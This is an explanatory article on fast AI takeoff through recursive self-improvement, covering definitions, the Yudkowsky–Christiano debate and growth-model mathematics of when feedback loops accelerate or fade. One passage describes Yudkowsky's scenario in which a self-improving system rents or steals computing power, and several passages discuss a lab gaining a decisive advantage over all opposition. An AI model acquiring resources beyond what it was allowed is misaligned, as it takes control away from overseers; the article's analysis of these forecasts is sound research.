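# Fast takeoff through recursive self-improvement, and how general AI systems fare against specialised tools

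## What do "fast takeoff" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts many years. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect RSI to drive it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

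For decades, recursive self-improvement was mostly speculation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI company staff, academics and forecasters. It finds that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones. The participants disagreed about where this leads. Some expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while others expected progress to level off short of human level in at least some important areas.

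### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the network processes a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This requires a huge amount of compute, the combined computing power of many chips, and a long training run can last three months or more.

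The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a checker grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in maths and coding, where checks are quick and reliable. AI already builds some of these practice tasks. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

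Researchers also run experiments throughout, many on small models, to find out whether a new algorithm or data mix is worth using at full scale. The computing power used for these experiments is called experimental compute. Running a finished model (inference) also uses compute, whether the model is answering a customer or writing training code for its own developer.

Toner and colleagues use "AI research and development" (AI R&D) to mean all scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, including data collection, new training procedures, and the design and manufacture of better chips. Answering customers falls outside it, and raising money and managing office space are not core research work either, though companies need them to keep doing research. Within AI R&D, Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping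 experiments running, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas deserve compute. AI has progressed further on the engineering tasks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company's Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

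### One term, several meanings

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The system can improve its own files or build a new system from scratch, and the gains can explode, speed progress up by some fixed multiple, or quickly fizzle out.

Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" much more narrowly, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, defines the term similarly in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, as AI R&D with no human intervention. AI companies do not agree on what it means, according to Associated Press reporters in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

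Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term broadly to AI that helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. Under a narrower definition, a model must fully train its successor. That has not happened yet, but the same article reports that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a better than 60% chance of it by the end of 2028.

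In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that almost any technology improves itself under the loosest definition. They mostly set the term aside and study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A company could reach this with people still on its staff, or could replace every researcher with AI and still not reach it if new ideas became hard enough to find.

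"Intelligence explosion" is similarly ambiguous. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Progress at ten times today's pace for two years would be an explosion in the first sense but not the second.

### Four claims that people run together

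The story in which a company automates its AI research and soon dominates the world contains at least four claims: AI can automate AI research, automation speeds up AI progress, faster progress leads to still faster progress, and the leading company becomes dominant. Any of the first three could be true while the next one is false.

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. The cost condition matters because a system that matched a researcher at a hundred times the price would change little. Research that is automatable may still not be automated, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job.

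AI can speed up AI research without fully automating it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. A company can meet this threshold while people still direct every project. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Cotra works there but did not work on that assessment. Conversely, extensive automation may speed up research only modestly if the remaining human tasks limit the pace.

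It is harder to tell whether the speed-up feeds itself. If AI doubles the productivity of a laboratory's researchers and productivity then stays at that level, progress runs at twice the old pace but does not accelerate further. For progress to keep accelerating, the resulting better models must raise productivity again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle" scenario in which AI takes over more and more of the research but capabilities still level off. Good treated an intelligence explosion as certain once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reject that inference because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could break the loop.

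Faster AI progress widens a leader's margin, as Ord notes. If a rival trails by six months and the leader's progress speeds up tenfold, that six-month gap will contain what used to be five years of advances. But this is a lead in AI capability. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition, also depends on what the AI can do outside the laboratory and how soon others catch up. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one through faster AI progress, but also that the spread of the technology to others could help keep power in check.

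### How fast is fast?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Much of the current debate is about takeoffs he would have called moderate, and many writers now call a takeoff of a few months fast.

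In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. World output currently takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy, and it could be over in well under a decade.

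The two measures can give different answers. If a company's models went from human level to far beyond it in three months, while factories, hospitals and regulators needed fifteen years to absorb the results, the takeoff would be fast in calendar time but might well be slow by Christiano's test. Favaro and Clark expect something like this gap even if AI development becomes fully automatic. They write that bottlenecks in the outside world would still set the pace for most people.

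### Software and hardware

AI progress has two technical sources. Hardware advances give developers more or better chips. Software advances are any improvements that get more out of the chips developers already have, through better algorithms, data, code or better-run research.

Economists often track the software side through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also include performance on useful tasks.

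Software loops can run faster because nobody has to build anything physical. Chan and colleagues argue that if an AI system finds a cheaper way to train or run models, its developer can put the improved system to work on research almost at once. If the system designs a better chip, the benefit comes only after years of manufacturing and construction. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved successor that does the next round of research. For software this can be short but not zero, since training a new model may take months. Developers can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training.

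This difference in speed explains why so much of the literature concerns the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code produce the whole acceleration while the stock of chips stays the same. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines this scenario.

### General systems and specialised tools

A general system is a single AI system that can do many different kinds of task and take on new ones without being rebuilt. Claude, for example, can debug software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. A specialised tool does one task or works in one field. Stockfish, a chess engine, plays chess far better than any human but can't do anything else.

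Toner and colleagues found experts divided on whether an AI able to do AI research must be general. Some thought it obvious that such a system would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would need costly new data and much trial and error in each new field. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same doubt in their models by separating narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy.

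### Two ways to measure capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the index and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, σ(α(C − D)). Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Because the tests overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

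The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a ten-point gain does not translate directly into useful work. Like the benchmarks it is built from, the index is biased towards questions with clear answers. Estimates of acceleration from benchmark scores can also be fragile. METR's central finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

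METR's time horizon has more natural units. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks take humans longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts to about 3.3-fold growth a year. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year.

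A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave it alone with one. The 12 hours refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Toner and colleagues also warn that the tests badly underrepresent "messy" work, which has vague goals, a lot of context, other people to deal with and no easy way to measure success. The tests also have too few long tasks. METR added some in its 2026 update, but could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what the tests could measure. Toner and colleagues expect that highly automated AI research will require systems that can reliably finish work that takes a person several months.

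## Why might self-improvement lead to a fast takeoff?

The original argument takes up only a few sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He thought it would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. His case for an intelligence explosion runs roughly as follows:

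1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Better designers find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. **(Good neither states this premise nor argues for it.)**
5. Each machine therefore designs a much better one, and an intelligence explosion leaves human intelligence far behind.

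Without premise 4, the machines could go on improving by ever smaller amounts and never get far. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls his version the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. With a 10% gain each time, 49 generations would multiply intelligence by more than 100. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers. But it only has to hold long enough for intelligence to get from human level to far beyond it.

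Even with premise 4, the argument doesn't show that the explosion would be fast, since each generation might take ten years. Chalmers thought it reasonable to guess that superintelligence would follow within years, but adopted the more cautious estimate of "within decades". His case for speed also assumes that these systems would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

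In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) replaced the missing premise with the question of how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear chain reaction.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the same k had applied to the immediate neutrons alone, the number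 would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of the reaction depends on both the return, k, and the delay before each round, which for AI is the generation time.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If k is well below 1, improvements become too hard to find and self-improvement stops. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and people have some chance to react. He associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the delays are short, there is an intelligence explosion, in which the system rewrites its own code and rents or steals more computing power rather than waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky expected something like the third outcome, but he was very unsure how long it would take, allowing for anything from seconds to years.

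He prefers software to chip factories because of compound interest. If a system could earn 0.1% an hour and reinvest the gains all year, its resources would grow more than 6,000-fold, compared with 100-fold for an investment that returns 100 times its value after a year.

### The evolution of human brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have achieved far more than four times as much. Evolution also didn't seem to slow down as brains improved. By his figures, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after the early ancestor *Australopithecus*, and modern humans appeared about 1.8 million years after that. If each step had been ten times harder than the last, the second should have taken much longer.

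Yudkowsky also drew on the brain's energy use. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, which is a heavy burden for an animal that has to find its own food. If a mutation makes the brain more efficient but extra thinking is worth little, brains should evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Instead, they grew, and he concluded that better brain design had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

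Evolution achieved this very inefficiently. A gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Evolution also doesn't get better at designing brains as the brains improve, whereas an AI that improved itself would get better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving system either to get stuck or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

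One objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may be a one-off gain. Humans can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned, and there are far more of them. If language explains most of the gap, better brains explain less of it, and an AI trained on human writing already has much of the benefit. Yudkowsky accepted that humans had crossed thresholds such as language, but thought there were probably more to cross. People cannot, for example, copy a skill directly from one brain to another or rewrite how their own minds work.

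The other evidence Yudkowsky listed is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. But better algorithms let the later program Deep Rybka 3 rate about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, with about a fifth of the computing power. In science as a whole, he suspected that exponentially growing investment was buying only constant progress. The fossil record counts against the idea that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve just below the human level, but it doesn't provide a value of k for AI research, where the difficulties may be quite different.

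### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

A system's intelligence, I, grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where optimisation power, O, is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most of that effort, O rises with I.

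In a simple case, O equals I, intelligence starts at 1, and time is in years. If recalcitrance stays constant at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = I and intelligence grows exponentially, reaching about 2.7 after one year and 148 after five. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, so that R also equals I, the equation becomes dI/dt = 1 and intelligence reaches only 6 after five years. By then the system puts in six times the original effort, but improvements are also six times harder, so it keeps improving itself at a constant rate.

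Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast, either. If recalcitrance were constant at 100 instead of 1, intelligence would take about 69 years to double. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve above becomes a straight line. Bostrom's ratio is therefore most useful for organising the argument. Modern growth models replace "intelligence" with quantities researchers can estimate, such as algorithmic efficiency.

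Bostrom gave reasons to expect high optimisation power and low recalcitrance. A promising project would attract more people and money, and later the system would do most of the work itself. Recalcitrance might be low because of "overhangs", resources that a new system could use at once, such as idle computers or the text on the internet. *Superintelligence 6* objects that overhangs give one-off gains, which developers had probably used up already. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends on a very large rise in optimisation power.

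### Copying, speed and available chips

A developer can run as many copies of a trained AI system as the available chips allow, whereas a human researcher takes decades to train and can't be copied. Copies could also work together better than people do. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess match, played over the internet, between Kasparov and "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Its members could share suggestions but could not pool their skill the way identical AI systems might.

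AI could also think faster than people. Neurons fire roughly a hundred times a second, so a one-second mental process can have at most about a hundred sequential steps, while a computer processor performs billions in that time. Speed matters because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and hiring more people does not remove the wait.

Chalmers traces an extreme version of the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose chip designers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those chips then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would stop the process at some point. Yudkowsky made a similar argument as a teenager, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter much more than faster chips.

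Faster thinking helps less when researchers have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky gave the example of astronomers, who would gain little from working twice as fast because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But he also noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, rather than equipment, limit progress in most fields.

The third source of speed is computing power that already exists when AI first becomes able to do the research. If the first such system needs only a small share of the world's chips, its developer can quickly run it on many more. Yudkowsky imagined an incautious group trying a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Such a large jump is less plausible if the first system already uses much of the available supply, as a frontier model might. Even then, the developer can run many copies of the finished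 model on the chips that trained it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered these arguments in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone can build an AI able to overpower the rest of the world, someone can build a slightly worse one. That system would already be enormously valuable in business and war, so developers would want to build it as soon as they could. If it makes sense to raise money today to train a world-dominating system, it would have made sense to raise half as much six months earlier to train one that was only transformative. He concluded that AI would transform the economy before a system able to overpower the world existed.

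Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting an AI that is mediocre at it to come before one that is great at it. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump when evolution happened to produce it. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

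Yudkowsky disagreed, and the two debated the question at length in 2021. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have almost none of the impact of a complete one. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of the machinery of the human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. He also argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but that would hardly matter if approval and manufacturing took months.

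His objection about self-improvement uses the chain reaction again. A small change in k, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows without limit. An AI might therefore be mediocre at self-improvement for only a month, or even an hour, before becoming great at it. This is a serious problem for Christiano if the AI improves itself without human help. It is less of a problem while human researchers still do much of the work, because a small increase in AI's contribution then speeds up progress only slightly.

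The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's treatment of evolution, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. According to the essay's discussion of the chimpanzee comparison, if a few simple changes to an ape brain made it far better at accumulating culture, simple changes to neural networks might bring similar jumps. If the necessary changes were complicated, there is less reason to expect AI researchers to find them suddenly.

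The history of past technologies supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, although it considers the question open. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

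*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) also separates two questions that the debate combines: whether general AI arrives suddenly, and whether progress explodes after it arrives. General AI could arrive gradually and still set off an explosion. Smooth progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

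### What the two sides expect before takeoff

In Yudkowsky's view, the world economy grows at near its usual rate until very late. AI may already be impressive and profitable, but there is little warning in economic statistics. The best prototypes are well ahead of anything on sale, and the decisive change happens inside a research project, when a system crosses a threshold and starts improving much faster.

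Christiano expects the disruption to start earlier. He thinks AI will speed up research, attract huge investment and change whole industries while it is still clearly short of a decisive system. He also expects rivals to have systems nearly as good as the leader's, and the takeoff to be slow by his own economic test.

So far, the evidence on AI research fits Christiano's view better. Companies have used AI to help build AI for many months without a takeoff, which counts against the idea that the mediocre stage lasts only hours or weeks. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems still depend on people and have not reached the threshold. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted has not happened yet, and if a fast takeoff began first, he would be wrong.

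## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

The loop speeds up if better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists compare these two effects with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Applied to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency, its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

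The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them test the same idea or wait for one another's results, so λ is usually below 1. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 52%.

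The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about a quarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

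With a fixed staff and a positive β, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Exponential growth requires a growing staff. If the staff grows exponentially, progress settles at the rate where the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty, and efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is called the returns to research, r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5.

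### Replacing human researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. AI labour is therefore computing power times efficiency, or L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A on the right is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β), which leaves three cases:

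- If λ is greater than β, r and p are both above 1. The growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates.
- If λ equals β, r and p are both 1. The growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential.
- If λ is less than β, r and p are both below 1. The growth rate falls as efficiency rises, so progress fades.

The threshold is at 1 because the loop sustains itself only if each round of research creates enough AI labour for the next. When r is 1.5, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency one and a half times, which creates more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. When r is 0.7, it creates too little.

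Cunningham and colleagues describe the same threshold in terms of two feedback loops. Existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones, which contributes 1 − β. They also make AI better at research, which contributes λ in this simple case. Progress accelerates if the two add up to more than 1. Without the loop through AI, progress would accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors find that ideas get harder to find.

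The equation L = C · A leaves out human researchers. If a fixed number of people work alongside the AI, and the two are interchangeable, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research labour by less than 1%. The λ in the growth exponent is then multiplied by AI's share of the labour. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, AI would have to supply more than two-thirds of all research labour before progress could accelerate without outside help. Below that share, AI could make research much faster while the growth rate still declined.

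### A worked example

Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a rule that compares each doubling with the last. In the simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Here that is 2^(−0.2), or 87%. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes about 3.5 months, the third takes 3, and the sixth takes 2. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time:

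4 + 3.48 + 3.03 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 31 months

On a graph, efficiency climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line (an asymptote) at 31 months, passing every finite value before that date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The equation must stop matching reality at some earlier point, but until then it could fit well, and efficiency could rise many thousandfold.

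If λ is 0.28 instead, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 2^0.12 times as long as the last, or about 9% longer. One way to get a λ this low is to include experiments in the model of research. Davidson and Houlden treat research as a mixture of labour and experimental compute, and multiply λ by the weight of labour. A weight of 47% would turn a λ of 0.6 into 0.28.

The table compares these two cases with exponential growth. In all three, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes 4 months.

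| | Accelerating | Exponential | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 87% | 100% | 109% |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 15 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 23 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 29 months | 80 months | 197 months |

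The three cases look similar at first. After 15 months, the accelerating loop has made a 32-fold gain and the fading one roughly a tenfold gain, but the difference later becomes enormous. Even a fading loop continues to make gains, and a thousandfold gain in five years would be a dramatic change by most standards, though not an explosion.

The loop's fading also depends on the stock of chips staying fixed. If computing power grows exponentially, a loop that would otherwise fade settles into exponential growth, with efficiency growing λ/(β−λ) times as fast as computing power. With λ at 0.28, that is 2.3 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI chips doubles about every seven months. At that pace, efficiency would double every three months, but its growth would not accelerate.

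The speed of the whole process depends on the first doubling time, which r does not determine. If the first doubling took two months instead of four, every time in the table would halve. Two loops with the same r can also accelerate at different rates. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.1. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before, and the asymptote comes after about 60 months instead of 31.

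Papers use the letter r for both of these quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson use it for the returns to research. The difference is easy to miss because progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition. But the accelerating loop in the table has an r of 1.2 in Ord's notation and 1.5 in Eth and Davidson's. Davidson and Houlden also use p for λ times the weight of labour, which is not the growth exponent.

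### Returns that change along the way

So far we have assumed that r is constant, but it may well fall as the best ideas run out. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a limit, and subtract the same amount from r after every doubling so that r reaches zero at that limit.

This changes the worked example a lot. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and the limit is 20 doublings away, a millionfold gain. After seven doublings, r has fallen below 1. The eighth doubling is the fastest, at about 2.2 months, and every later one takes longer. There is no asymptote, and the acceleration ends well before the limit. So if r starts above 1, we can conclude only that progress would accelerate at first.

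Progress can also accelerate briefly because AI is good at improving only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each requiring half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Progress might look explosive while the computation required was falling rapidly, but it would then stall until someone improved the other process.

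Some parts of the system also have little room for improvement. For example, if kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, already use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

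### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord showed in August 2026 that this follows from raising A to a fixed power, and that other equations behave differently.

His test works for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of progress at each level of efficiency. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

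t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, there is an asymptote at t*. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the total is 1, so the asymptote comes after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

Ord's main example lies between these two. If f(A) = A · log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A still takes infinitely long to become infinite. The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. If time is in years and A starts at 2.7, it reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three, which would feel like an explosion to anyone living through it.

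Such an equation could arise if each AI researcher benefited slightly from the work of the others. If A is the number of researchers, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, total progress is proportional to A · log A. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Replacing log A with its square brings the asymptote back, and even a weak tendency for ideas to get harder to find could slow growth to exponential or below. Ord would have considered the case a minor one, except that the time each turn of the loop takes makes it much more likely.

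### Why generation time matters

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because an improvement cannot contribute to further research until it is part of a working system. Each step takes one generation time.

Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short for people to notice, and a continuous equation describes the result well enough, but a step in AI research may last months.

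If every step takes at least some minimum time, there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many steps fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. A continuous equation with f(A) = A² has an asymptote, but the stepwise version grows only as a double exponential.

Suppose that in the worked example r is 1.5 and progress starts at the same speed as before, but each generation takes three months and nothing learned during a generation speeds up research until the next one begins. In the continuous model, efficiency has risen nearly 50-million-fold after 30 months and is about to reach the asymptote at 31 months. In the stepwise version, it has risen about 300-fold. Growth still accelerates in the stepwise version, and the gain passes 800,000-fold after four years, but there is no asymptote at 31 months.

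An asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts. The condition fails if the nth generation takes 1/n years, because the total time grows without limit, but it holds if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, because the total is then finite. Solomonoff's example of chip designers who work twice as fast after each doubling meets the condition, because every generation takes half as long as the last.

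Ord proves that the only other necessary condition is that capability eventually exceeds every finite level. The gains don't have to get larger. In one of his examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, so the gains grow very quickly, but generation times shrink only as 1/n and there is no asymptote. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, and A goes to infinity in finite time.

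Doubling time can be misleading because it combines the length of a generation with the size of its improvement. If each generation takes three months but the improvements keep getting larger, the average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. The possible loops range from rewriting the software around a model, which may take seconds, to improving pretraining, which may take months, to replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, which may take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower loops kept going too.

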